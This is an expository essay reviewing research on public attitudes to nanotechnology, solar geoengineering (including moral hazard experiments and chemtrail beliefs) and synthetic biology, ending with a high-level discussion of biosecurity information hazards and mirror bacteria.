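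Another objection is that many of the answers were pseudo-opinions. The question about risks and benefits had no middle option, and about nine in ten people picked a side. But Simons and colleagues obtained the figures for another question in the same survey, which asked how people felt about nanotechnology and offered a middle option. On that question, 78 per cent answered "neither good nor bad". At least about two-thirds of the sample therefore took a side on risks and benefits while reporting no feeling either way. When the German survey asked about feelings without a middle option, 77 per cent said they felt good or very good.

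Kahan's team had partly anticipated this by telling people to skip any question on which they were unsure. They can also reply that random answers would not have lined up with people's values after they read the text. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing happened, but the experiment may still have recorded hundreds of weak first impressions, and nobody went back to ask whether they lasted. The 78 per cent also fits badly with the "rapid, visceral, emotional response" to nanotechnology described in Kahan and Rejeski's summary of the team's work, *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (2009).

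A 2008 poll by Hart Research, which Simons and colleagues reproduce, gave respondents more ways to avoid taking sides. Respondents stated their views before and after receiving information about risks and benefits.

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 20% | 30% |
| About equal | 25% | 38% |
| Risks greater | 7% | 23% |
| Not sure | 48% | 9% |

Most people who had been unsure formed a view after reading, and the largest group then held a middle position. Supporters outnumbered critics by almost three to one before reading and by 1.3 to one afterwards. Balanced information therefore increased the number of critics faster than the number of supporters in this poll, although the published totals can't show whether people's values influenced this change.

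The wording of the text may also have mattered more than its balance. Kahan and Rejeski describe a later experiment in which the team gave everyone balanced information but drew attention to different uses of nanotechnology. When the text emphasized consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits, while egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. When it emphasized monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. The benefits paragraph in the original text opened with consumer products such as food containers and stain-resistant clothing, so that text may have divided readers partly because it presented nanotechnology as something companies sell.

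A description meant to appeal to everyone, in which companies make money by cleaning up the environment, did not bring the groups together, though the team had hoped it would. Emphasizing that nanotechnology could reduce other dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater or biological attacks, made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier, perhaps because the examples alarmed them. Kahan and Rejeski conclude that a description's effects were still largely unpredictable and that communicators needed field trials with real scientists and real products.

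The same team found the basic pattern again in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues), an experiment with about 1,600 American adults. Independent tests are harder to find. *Contested science* gave people evidence on nanotechnology and on climate change and compared their beliefs before and afterwards. On nanotechnology, 8.8 per cent became more extreme in the direction they already leaned, compared with 11.9 per cent on climate change. Almost all of those whose views on nanotechnology hardened had strongly believed in its benefits from the start.

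This study sorted people by their earlier beliefs about the technology, whereas Kahan's team sorted them by their values, so it is not a replication. It suggests that evidence makes the views of only a minority more extreme, and that on nanotechnology this minority is mostly enthusiasts, not the alarmed citizens whom industry feared. Neither study shows whether the American worldview scales would predict the same division in Germany or Japan.

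### Reading alone and talking in a group

The workshops and the experiment conflict less than they appear to, because the workshops could not have detected a division as small as the one Kahan and colleagues found. Suppose a workshop included five hierarchical individualists and five egalitarian communitarians. If the groups' average answers differed by 0.24, one group's five answers would add up to about one step more than the other's. Nobody taking notes would notice that, particularly if they had not measured anyone's values beforehand.

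Discussion may also have kept people's views from diverging. In the 1,600-person experiment, the researchers attributed arguments about nanotechnology to invented policy experts whose values readers could guess. People tended to agree with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever side that expert took. But when experts of every outlook appeared on both sides, the views of readers with different values moved closer together. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that readers could then no longer use an expert's values as a shortcut and had to pay attention to the arguments.

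A good workshop partly resembles that arrangement because participants hear people unlike themselves argue for both sides. Workshop participants also had hours instead of minutes and discussed particular uses, so those who saw a need for cheaper energy had a shared reason for hope. A less flattering explanation is that people in a small group avoid openly disagreeing with strangers. Researchers could check by first measuring people's values, then randomly assigning them to read alone or join a mixed group, and asking for their views in private some weeks later.

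So far, the experiments offer better guidance on who should deliver a balanced message than on how to word it. If a brochure quotes a company scientist on the benefits and an environmental campaigner on the risks, readers can tell which side people like them are supposed to take, even though the brochure looks fair. It would be safer to quote a campaigner who sees benefits and a company scientist who worries about the risks, provided that both really hold those views.

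### The controversy that didn't come

John Gastil, a member of Kahan's team, thought it fair to expect that as nanotechnology gained a higher profile, attitudes toward it would divide along the same lines as attitudes toward nuclear power or climate change (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*). But its public profile hardly rose. Friedman and Egolf, whose research Pidgeon and colleagues summarize, found exceptionally little coverage of its health and environmental risks in mainstream American and British media between 2000 and 2009, and far more articles about its benefits. They also found no accident or scandal large enough to hold the media's attention.

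Pidgeon and colleagues therefore suggested in 2011 that nanotechnology might be an "attenuated hazard", one that attracts less public concern than its risks might warrant. Gastil's forecast was conditional, so the years without a dispute don't refute it. They also don't show that upstream engagement prevented one, since a few workshops reached very few people and the lack of a scandal would explain the calm equally well.

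Priest, Greenhalgh and Kramer (2009), in *Risk perceptions starting to shift?*, followed a panel of 76 Americans whose views of the risks and benefits at first resembled those of 177 experts. By the first follow-up survey, the panel's views had begun to diverge from the experts'. Siegrist and Keller found that labelling products as containing nanotechnology made people see more risk and less benefit in them. The NanoJury had asked for better labelling, and people may well have a right to it, but regulators should not expect it to reassure people.

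A later survey, used in *Affect and Cognition in Attitude Formation toward Familiar and Unfamiliar Attitude Objects*, found that about 72 per cent of respondents had heard the word "nanotechnology", but only 39 per cent said they knew what it meant. People's feelings were more closely tied to their overall attitudes when the technology was unfamiliar. Simons and colleagues had warned in 2009 that favourable attitudes based on so little knowledge could change suddenly if news reports linked nanotechnology to people who had been harmed.

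## Public views of solar geoengineering and the moral hazard worry

Many people who study solar geoengineering fear that the public will like the idea and stop bothering about emissions. This is nearly the opposite of companies' fear that the public would turn against nanotechnology. Researchers call the problem moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a shopkeeper well insured against theft may take less care over locking up. If their fear is justified, even an accurate brochure about solar geoengineering could do harm. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2014) cites a review that attributes the near-silence on the subject among scientists and politicians before 2006 to this worry.

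The moral hazard worry is that people who hear that particles could cool the planet will feel less threatened by climate change and so support fewer emission cuts. Supporters of research predict the opposite, that the news will make people feel more threatened by climate change and so want more cuts. People might also keep the same view of climate change but fear the particles, and support cuts so that nobody ever needs to use them.

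Researchers can test part of the moral hazard worry by telling some people about geoengineering and others nothing, then comparing the two groups' support for emission cuts.

### Who expects to slacken

In an experiment in the summer of 2013, Corner and Pidgeon gave 610 UK adults a factsheet that ended with a quotation from Professor North, the invented expert who also appeared in their test of natural analogies. In one version, Professor North warned that talk of a "Plan B" would distract people from cutting emissions. In another, the professor welcomed geoengineering because people could carry on driving and flying. A third version was neutral.

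Participants found the moral hazard warning the most convincing. However, the rival quotation was a fairly weak counterargument, because its point was only that a reduction in emissions cuts would be acceptable. Corner and Pidgeon acknowledge that they could instead have tested the argument that geoengineering would not reduce cuts at all.

Everyone in the experiment read about geoengineering, so it can't show whether hearing about it changes support for emissions cuts, but it does show who expects it to. Corner and Pidgeon distinguish three kinds of moral hazard: I might do less, other people might, or politicians might. People who were sceptical about climate change, who valued wealth and status, or who belonged to higher socio-economic groups were more likely to say that they themselves would feel less inclined to change their behaviour. People who cared more about others' welfare tended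 to predict that other people and politicians would do less, but not that they themselves would.

The sceptics' answers are hard to interpret, because someone who never intended to fly less can agree that geoengineering makes them "less inclined" to do so without changing their behaviour.

### Experiments with money and taxes

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2016, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) observed what people did with real money. They randomly assigned German members of an online panel to three groups. The first read about climate change, the second also read about putting particles into the stratosphere, and the third read extra text about climate change to control for the length of the text. Each person then had €10 to keep or to spend on carbon offsets, at €1 per 50 kilograms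 of carbon dioxide.

The 658 people in the final sample bought an average of 4.0 offsets after the basic text, 4.6 after the text on particles and 4.2 after the longer climate text. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, such as education and how effective people thought offsets were, the text on particles raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets, a statistically significant increase.

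That adjustment is a weakness, because some of the answers it used came after people had read the texts. If reading about a planet-wide technology made offsets seem feeble, and some people bought fewer as a result, an analysis that compares only people with the same opinion of offsets would miss that reduction. The unadjusted averages are safer. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the effect of the text about particles between a fall of 0.1 offsets and a rise of 1.3. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large moral hazard among these participants, but weak evidence that the information made them buy more offsets.

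The sample also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished the survey. Most had gone through it too fast to have read the material, but 210 had answered "don't know" to at least one of the main questions. Leaving out those 210 matters because the technology is unfamiliar.

Merk and colleagues also examined why people who read about the particles bought more offsets. Of this group, 42 per cent said they had become more alarmed about climate change and only 3 per cent less alarmed, but those whose alarm had not changed also bought more. The researchers concluded that people were trying to prevent the use of the particles. This is plausible for those who rejected research on the technology, but those who accepted laboratory research also bought more offsets.

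Other experiments have mostly found either no effect or more support for cutting emissions:

- The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* reports an experiment in two countries in which people who read a newspaper article about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than those who read about pollution controls or an unrelated subject. Readers of the pollution article were also the most divided along cultural lines, perhaps because people who admire free markets find a technical remedy less threatening than regulation.
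- Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote in a referendum on a national carbon tax. Those who had received information about solar geoengineering were significantly more likely to support the tax. A later account of the study says the increase occurred among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, and that its main analysis has the same weakness as the German one.
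- Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, had participants earn money and then make choices with it. They found no significant effect, and went further by running equivalence tests. In such a test, researchers decide how small an effect would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Theirs did.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) describes a campaign by Christine Merk and Gernot Wagner that reached about 340,000 people through the Facebook page of an American environmental group. They counted likes and newsletter sign-ups, which are real actions but cost almost nothing. Mentioning geoengineering made no difference except in posts with extreme messages.

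### What the description promises

The clearest evidence for moral hazard comes from a 2019 American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues. People who read that with geoengineering "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change became less supportive of policies to cut emissions. A more moderate description had no such effect. Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, add that the optimistic description affected conservatives and moderates but not liberals.

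This result is not very surprising, because the text more or less said that further cuts were unnecessary. But it shows that the worry is realistic if advocates oversell the technology. At the time, American readers were more likely to come across warnings. Bolsen and colleagues analysed 71 news articles from 2014 to 2022 and found that 87 per cent discussed the technology's possible risks and about 40 per cent raised moral hazard.

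Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, tested a description that gave both benefits and risks. They registered their plan in advance and surveyed 2,509 Americans in April 2024. A quarter read about stratospheric particles, a quarter about cutting emissions, a quarter about both, and the rest about neither. Most readers took in the information. About 70 per cent of those who read about the particles later recognized sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere as an approach some experts considered promising, compared with about 20 per cent of the others.

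The information did not significantly change average support for eight policies to cut emissions, but it did change intermediate beliefs in the causal chain. People who had read about the particles were less confident that technology would solve global warming without large cuts, by 0.14 standard deviations, and more likely to think that delay would force people to use unproven technologies with harmful consequences, by 0.20 standard deviations. The first step in the moral hazard chain therefore did not occur, since balanced information did not make people feel that technology would save them.

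The experiment supported the first step of the rival chain, that the information raises fear of unproven technologies, but not the second, that this fear raises support for cuts. The second effect may have been too weak to detect. If raising fear by one standard deviation raises support by 0.3 (an invented figure), then the information, which raised fear by 0.2, would raise support by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment of this size could easily miss that.

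Antoan and colleagues found a hint that people who began with little concern about climate change became more supportive of emissions cuts, but the difference between them and everyone else narrowly missed statistical significance. This fits the Cultural Cognition Project's finding better than Corner and Pidgeon's. In Corner and Pidgeon's study, sceptics were less likely than others to say that geoengineering made the risks seem worse.

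*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024), a preprint, reports an experiment with 2,000 American voters in which messages presented geoengineering as a complement to emission cuts, a substitute for them, or a moral hazard. Whether the message came from a source in the reader's own party affected support more than how the message presented geoengineering.

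### Governments and companies

None of these experiments measured what governments or companies would do, and moral hazard could be more serious among them. A minister who wants to postpone an unpopular fuel tax could use geoengineering as an excuse, even if they felt just as threatened by climate change as before. An oil company could use it to argue against regulation, even if every voter who heard of the technology became keener on cutting emissions. Merk and colleagues state that their results do not bear on policymakers or interest groups.

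Moral hazard would also be hard to detect, because nobody can observe how far a government would have cut emissions if geoengineering had never come up. Corner and Pidgeon point to adaptation, such as building sea walls, as a precedent. People once worried that discussing adaptation would distract from cutting emissions, and it is now an ordinary part of climate policy. This shows how a controversial option can become normal, but it doesn't show whether governments would have cut emissions more without adaptation.

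Belief in moral hazard could influence policy even if the belief is wrong. Antoan and colleagues cite a study by Andrews and colleagues in which people making policy decisions were less willing to use geoengineering because they expected others to respond by doing less to limit climate change. The study found no sign that others would.

### What people say about it

*Global Surveys Challenge Assumptions on Public Opinion of SRM* (Baum) summarizes a Danish-based team's surveys of 30,284 people in 30 countries about solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM). Typically 75 to 80 per cent of respondents knew very little or nothing about it, but 62 per cent in middle-income countries supported the broader use of stratospheric particles, compared with 40 per cent in high-income countries. Support for planting forests was far higher, at 88 and 83 per cent respectively.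 Respondents also agreed slightly, on average, that solar geoengineering would reduce the motivation to cut emissions. The public therefore shares the experts' worry to some extent, perhaps because people are thinking of other people's motivation rather than their own, as many of Corner and Pidgeon's participants were.

The same project held 44 focus groups in 22 countries, one urban and one rural in each, with 323 participants. Groups in poorer countries were more hopeful about the technology but also had more worries, including rich countries' failure to cut their emissions and the danger of conflict between states.

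In many countries, the groups favoured small field trials but wanted them to show how the technology would affect the wider world. A small trial can show how particles behave in the air near the release, but scientists would need something close to full deployment to learn how they would affect rainfall or harvests in distant countries. A survey measuring only support would not detect this mistake. In the 30-country surveys, 57 per cent supported small trials, and if some respondents shared the groups' belief, they were supporting an experiment that nobody can carry out. The organizers had not explained what different trials could achieve, so they can't say how many people would have changed their minds had they known.

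In *Like diamonds in the sky?*, Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,013 people in Mexico, the UK and the US after news that a start-up had released test balloons in Mexico. They showed people news-style reports that varied in where the activity took place, who was behind it, and its scale and purpose. The reports had little effect, although people were more supportive of universities than of start-ups. Mexican respondents were more supportive of the technology than British or American ones, even though the Mexican government had announced steps to restrict geoengineering.

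Americans looked much less favourable towards research in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The team based its survey of 3,076 people on 64 interviews with local experts, such as officials and energy workers, and ten focus groups with members of the public. A mental-models study also uses interviews to design a survey, but this team did not draw an expert diagram. About 33 per cent of respondents supported research and 44 per cent opposed it, whereas two earlier surveys had found more than 70 per cent in favour. Buck and colleagues warn against concluding that support has collapsed, because the survey's introductory paragraph described several risks and may have put people off.

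When asked what first came to mind, a quarter of respondents rejected solar geoengineering in strong terms, and only ten people in the sample were enthusiastic. Another 110 thought of solar panels, which are unrelated, and 13 thought of an episode of *The Simpsons* in which a businessman blocks out the sun. The solar panel answers suggest that the name misleads some people, as "storage" and "disposal" can for carbon dioxide.

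Longer discussion in Britain led to more favourable views. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) reports on 52 people who spent more than 17 hours in autumn 2025 hearing from 19 specialists and talking in small groups. Most had never heard of the technology, and some at first compared it to science fiction. By the end, many strongly supported research, especially computer modelling, if it followed certain principles. Few supported large outdoor experiments or deployment.

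The participants drew up six principles, including that research must not divert attention or resources from cutting emissions. This principle applies to funders and governments, so the participants located the moral hazard in the decisions of institutions, which the experiments leave out. They disagreed about whether to bar private companies from research.

The Natural Environment Research Council, which commissioned the dialogue, is also spending £10.5 million on modelling solar geoengineering. Hopkins Van Mil reports that hearing from scientists who do such research was one of the moments that changed people's minds. Critics of the research could reasonably ask for a similar exercise with a different sponsor, though neither fact makes the participants' conclusions wrong.

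### The belief that it has already begun

Some people do arrive at interviews with a detailed model of solar geoengineering, because they believe that governments are already spraying chemicals from aircraft. The older form of this belief is that the white trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails", containing substances meant to harm or control the population. No evidence supports it, but someone who believes it can already answer most of an interviewer's questions, such as who does the spraying, from what, and with what effect.

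Three surveys asked whether the government has a secret program that uses aircraft to put harmful chemicals into the air.

| Survey | Completely true | Partly or somewhat true |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, United States, Canada and UK | 2.6% | 14% |
| 2016, United States | 9% | 19–29% |
| Buck and colleagues, United States | 9.9% | 10.3% |

Firm belief was much more common in the two later surveys than in the 2010 survey, though the 2010 survey covered three countries. The figures don't show a further rise after 2016, and the total in the latest survey is lower. When Buck and colleagues asked whether the US government was putting chemicals into the air to counteract global warming, 21 per cent said this was at least somewhat true, and half were unsure.

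Many of these answers may be pseudo-opinions. Only 41 people, or 1.3 per cent, brought up chemtrails or weather control when asked what solar geoengineering made them think of. Others may not have considered a government programme until they were asked about it. But the uncertainty still matters to communicators, because only 22 per cent were sure that no such programme exists. A leaflet saying that scientists are studying how to release particles from aircraft could look like a partial confession to a reader who already suspects that there is a programme.

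Buck and colleagues argue that such beliefs are more than misinformation. They use the term "para-environmentalism" for ideas that grow out of ordinary environmental worries but lack evidence and circulate outside environmental organizations. One interviewee, who had spent years studying climate change, blamed metals in aircraft fuel for the disappearance of birds and bees. A focus group participant in West Virginia went from talking about weather control to talking about recycling, having concluded that carefully sorted rubbish all went to the same landfill.

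The interviews make this interpretation plausible, but the survey offers little support for it. People who saw themselves as environmentally concerned were no more or less likely to hold the beliefs, while conservatives were clearly more likely to. A simple correction would still be incomplete, because telling the West Virginian that nobody is spraying would answer the claim about aircraft but not the complaint that people can't check what officials do. Buck and colleagues recommend giving people accurate information before the false beliefs take hold, along with two-way discussions in which experts answer questions.

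### Putting public reactions into the scenarios

Climate scientists usually study solar geoengineering by assuming that somebody deploys it and calculating what happens to temperature and rainfall. *Models and scenarios for solar radiation modification need to include human perceptions* (Beckage, Lacasse and colleagues, 2025) proposes including people's perception of risk in these calculations. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Fear, trust and other human factors are vital yet overlooked piece* (2025), the team's framework covers public trust, moral hazard and how threatening people find climate change. Raimi, a team member who also ran the experiment with the optimistic description, argues that fear could lead people to block research on a useful tool, and that false confidence could weaken support for cutting emissions.

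In a hypothetical example, a conventional scenario might assume that emissions lead to 2.5 degrees of warming and that particles reduce that warming by 1 degree.

| Public reaction | Warming without particles | Cooling from particles | Resulting warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional scenario) | 2.5° | 1.0° | 1.5° |
| Complacency, so smaller emission cuts | 3.0° | 1.0° | 2.0° |
| Alarm, so larger emission cuts | 2.2° | 1.0° | 1.2° |
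| Fear, so no deployment | 2.5° | 0° | 2.5° |

The physics of the particles is the same in every row that includes spraying. The first column of figures also shows the conditions the world would return to if the spraying stopped, so complacency makes a sudden halt more dangerous too.

In a mental-models study, this would make the public's reaction part of the expert baseline, much as trust belongs in a diagram of a nuclear emergency. If an interviewee said "people will just carry on driving," researchers could then treat the remark as a claim about a factor in the diagram and compare it with evidence, instead of setting it aside as an attitude.

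There is little evidence for drawing such arrows. The experiments measured how people in a few rich countries reacted within minutes of reading a short text, but a scenario depends on how people would react over decades, including after the weather had become cooler. Even people alarmed by a factsheet might relax at that point. For now, modellers could run a scenario once with a positive arrow and once with a negative one, and report how far the results differ.

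The proposal also makes it harder to write a brochure about solar geoengineering, because the brochure is meant to change beliefs that the diagram now includes. Its writers would have to estimate how the brochure would affect support for emission cuts, and test drafts for that effect as well as for accuracy.

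## Synthetic biology and talking about technologies that could be misused

Synthetic biologists design and build biological parts and organisms, for example to make medicines or fuels. Much of their research is dual-use, because knowledge that helps doctors stop an outbreak may also help someone cause one. So if a diagram of solar geoengineering should include the public's reaction, a diagram of synthetic biology should also include a person who is trying to cause harm.

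### Putting an adversary in the diagram

Someone planning an attack will look for the weakest safeguard, so the benefit of strengthening one depends on what the attacker does next. Corrosion of nuclear waste containers is different, because strengthening one container does not make another corrode faster. In a hypothetical example, an attacker can choose between a method with a 10 per cent chance of success and another with an 8 per cent chance. A new safeguard cuts the first figure to 5 per cent. This would halve the risk if the attacker could not switch methods, but an attacker who can switch will use the second, so the risk falls only to 8 per cent.

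The danger also depends on the attacker. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that information that is dangerous in the hands of a hostile state can be harmless in those of a terrorist without the money, equipment or skill to use it.

Warnings can even give people the idea of misusing a technology. Lewis and colleagues cite a report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. This is only one case, and al-Qaeda was reacting to a government's fears, not to a public information leaflet. But it means the message itself may belong in the diagram as an influence on the risk.

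### How much skill misuse takes

Many policy reports have claimed that synthetic biology is making dangerous work easy for untrained people. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) disputed this in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, after years of attending meetings on synthetic biology and biological weapons and after a workshop with 23 specialists. Their main argument is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't get from a published paper and learn instead by working alongside someone who has it.

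For example, students in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition, usually get a lot of help from senior scientists. One student gave up on laboratory work because the project left too little time to learn the basics. Participants in the workshop compared the field with aeronautics, where engineers build planes from standard parts but an ordinary person can't build and fly one. Jefferson and colleagues also describe Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had a well-equipped laboratory in the 1990s and tried repeatedly to spread disease, but never made anyone ill that way. They say explicitly that they are not denying the threat.

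In a second paper, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) argue that fears of misuse are exaggerated and, more importantly, misplaced, because policymakers concentrate on access to materials and publications and overlook the skills and organizations that a weapons programme needs. None of the six influential reports they list used the term "tacit knowledge". They also compare two articles by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker. The first, from 2006, did not mention tacit knowledge and had 96 citations by 2014. The second, from 2011, discussed it in depth and had five. The older article had more time to collect citations, but it also averaged more per year, about 12 compared with fewer than two.

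Marris and colleagues suggest that promoters of synthetic biology want it to sound easy, and that biosecurity organizations need a threat to manage. These interests may explain why people repeat the claim that synthetic biology is easy, but they don't show that the claim is false. Sociologists of science also have an interest in tacit knowledge being seen as important, because they study it.

Biosecurity specialists reply that the barriers are falling. Jefferson and colleagues quote the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, who described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for tacit knowledge. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022) argues that the risk may grow as biotechnology becomes more powerful and more accessible. If they are right, the difficulties students had around 2010 are poor evidence of what students can do now. The need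 for tacit knowledge also protects people mainly against amateurs, since a trained scientist already has much of it.

History doesn't settle the matter either. Jefferson and colleagues count three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people between 1984 and 2001, each of which caused few or no deaths. But even if the chance of a mass-casualty attack were 2 per cent a year, there would be a 55 per cent chance of thirty years passing without one (0.98³⁰ = 0.55). Lewis and colleagues treat such uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating this kind of hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

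Some of this disagreement comes from experts answering different questions, so a researcher could ask each of them separately about amateurs and trained teams, and about today and ten years from now. A US National Academies committee took a similar approach in a study that the Department of Defense and other agencies requested in 2016. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (2024), the committee's framework helps analysts identify the bottlenecks that still prevent misuse and watch for changes. In a baseline, an arrow labelled "skill needed", with a date and a type of attacker, would be more useful than one labelled "synthetic biology makes attacks easier".

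### What people thought of synthetic biology

Researchers studied public opinion of synthetic biology with surveys and group discussions, and none of the main studies followed the mental-models procedure. The Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, commissioned four national surveys. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology* (2013) reports the last, a telephone survey of 804 Americans. It found that 23 per cent had heard more than "just a little" about synthetic biology, up from 9 per cent in 2008. When asked what they thought it was, 10 per cent suggested artificial limbs or organs and 9 per cent suggested synthetic oils or materials.

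Interviewers asked about risks and benefits, read out a short description of both, and asked again.

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 18% | 24% |
| About equal | 40% | 38% |
| Risks greater | 15% | 33% |
| Not sure | 27% | 5% |

Critics of synthetic biology overtook supporters after people heard a description of it, whereas supporters of nanotechnology still outnumbered critics after a balanced description in Hart's 2008 poll. The synthetic biology description gave people more to be alarmed about because it mentioned weapons and the creation of artificial life.

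When asked which concern mattered most, 28 per cent of respondents chose harmful uses such as biological weapons, 27 per cent chose the morality of creating artificial life, 20 per cent chose human health and 12 per cent chose the environment. They may have been partly repeating the description, but not entirely, because more of them chose human health, which it did not name, than harm to the environment, which it did.

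Despite these worries, 61 per cent thought research should continue, while 34 per cent wanted a ban until scientists understood the risks better. A bare majority supported engineering mosquitoes to control disease, but majorities disliked the idea of new food additives or a fertilizer. In *Public Understanding of Synthetic Biology*, Pauwels (2013) reviews four years of this American research and describes the public as ambivalent, enthusiastic about uses that meet medical or environmental needs and wanting openness and accountability. The research included more than 30 hours of focus groups, according to the slides of Pauwels's talk *Lost in Translation* (2013).

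Akin, Rose and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the landscape of public attitudes on synthetic biology*, found that Americans generally did not feel informed about synthetic biology or consider it personally important, but had moral reservations about it. Many of the opinions in these surveys may therefore be lightly held. In Japan, Hibino, Yoshizawa and Minari (2019), in *Meaning of Ambiguity*, offered 994 people several intermediate answers about synthetic biology and genome editing, and about 80 per cent chose one of these.

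Braman, Mandel and Kahan surveyed 1,500 Americans for *Cultural Cognition and Synthetic Biology Risk Perceptions* and found that hierarchical, conservative and highly religious people were the most concerned about synthetic biology, although such people are usually sceptical of environmental risks. This was unexpected given the earlier experiments on nanotechnology, in which hierarchical individualists became keener on the technology after reading about it and egalitarian communitarians became warier. Braman, Mandel and Kahan suggest that people can express a commitment to traditional authority both by dismissing some risks and by taking others seriously.

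The Hart figures fit this finding. The share of evangelicals who thought the risks were greater rose from 16 to 43 per cent after they heard the description, while among people with no religion it rose only from 13 to 20 per cent. These subgroups are small, but the gap is large.

Religious differences also affect who should draw the diagram. *Scientists’ and the Public’s Views of Synthetic Biology* found substantial religious and ideological differences between researchers in the field and American adults. A panel of only these researchers could easily leave out the moral objection, which about a quarter of the public considered the most important.

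### Scientists' fear of the public

In *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat*, Marris (2015) argues that much of the effort to engage the public came from fear of the public. Marris calls the fear that people will fear synthetic biology "synbiophobia-phobia". In 2009, for example, a British research funder listed public perceptions as the main threat to the field, and mentioned the earlier dispute over genetically modified crops. Marris thinks this fear led institutions to ask how to make the public accept synthetic biology, and to treat its promised benefits as facts that nobody needed to discuss.

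The British public dialogue on synthetic biology in 2010 shows what mental-models studies could miss. Organizers brought together 129 people in groups that met three times, for 14 hours in total. According to Marris, the discussions raised five questions: what the research was for, why scientists wanted to do it, what they would gain, what else it would do, and how they knew they were right. The press release announced that most people supported the research with conditions. Marris complains that institutions took those conditions as a request for stricter risk regulation and better-intentioned scientists, although participants were also asking who sets the research agenda and who is accountable for it.

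Marris helped write the British government's plan for synthetic biology. Marris and a colleague persuaded the group to change a chapter's title from "Acceptability" to "Responsible Research and Innovation", but the published version still had a prominent "Public acceptability" subheading. This is good evidence of how some officials thought, though Marris is not a neutral witness, having had advice ignored. The officials' fear also had some basis, since people had protested against modified crops and the Hart survey found that information made Americans more worried. But the same survey found that a clear majority supported continuing research, which officials with this fear would not have expected.

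The two criticisms by Marris and colleagues also make the communicator's job awkward, because institutions that fear the public have a reason to downplay misuse and those that need a threat have a reason to emphasize it. Whichever message readers receive, it is sensible for them to ask what scientists will gain.

### Severity and safeguards without the method

For most hazards, a communicator can answer "How do you know you are right?" by showing the evidence, but some of the evidence about misuse may be an information hazard. Lewis and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

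They reject the idea that information is either safe and open or dangerous and secret. The danger depends partly on how much the information adds to what is already available. If an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to publish. The danger also depends on who might use the information. A few sophisticated attackers would probably find a piece that is easy to discover anyway, so publishing it helps defenders more than attackers. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might never have found even an easy piece on their own.

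Secrecy can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who withheld details of an apparently new toxin because no treatment seemed to exist. This limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually studied samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Trying to keep something secret late can be worse than not trying at all, because people who hear a public argument over whether to suppress it learn that it is worth finding.

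Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating hazards before the research begins, estimating how much the information would help people with good and bad intentions, and releasing it in whatever way most disadvantages those with bad intentions. They were writing about scientific papers, but a public message is an easier case because, under the mental-models method, it is already meant to include only facts that would change readers' decisions. A resident deciding whether to support spending on disease surveillance needs to know how bad an outbreak could be, who is responsible for preventing one and what the money would buy. Knowing how somebody might cause the outbreak would not help with that decision.

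A message could therefore say that a deliberate outbreak might kill a great many people, that specialists disagree about how likely one is, and that some companies that make DNA to order follow voluntary guidelines meant to prevent misuse. It could explain the disagreement in terms of skill and training without naming the skills. Readers also have a right to know that protection is incomplete, but the message should be more careful about safeguards that don't work, because a list of the gaps would help an attacker more than it would help readers.

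The main drawback of withholding details is lost credibility, because readers have to take part of the argument on trust. A communicator can limit this loss by saying that some details are missing and why, and by naming independent specialists who have seen them, preferably including someone known to doubt the threat. In the Hart survey, 69 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in university scientists to manage the risks and benefits of new technology, compared with 33 per cent for the federal government. An official warning based on undisclosed evidence would therefore start with less public trust than one from university scientists. No study seems to have tested whether readers find such a message convincing.

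### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, scientists publicly warned that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe, though nobody could yet make them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but known life relies on one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms.

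The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* says that nearly 40 scientists from several countries wrote a technical report and an article in *Science* arguing against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognize molecules partly by their orientation, so the scientists feared that people, animals and plants would have weak defences against these bacteria. In the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the geneticist Craig Venter, one of the group, calls for halting efforts to create mirror life until scientists understand the risks better, and for discussion with governments and the public.

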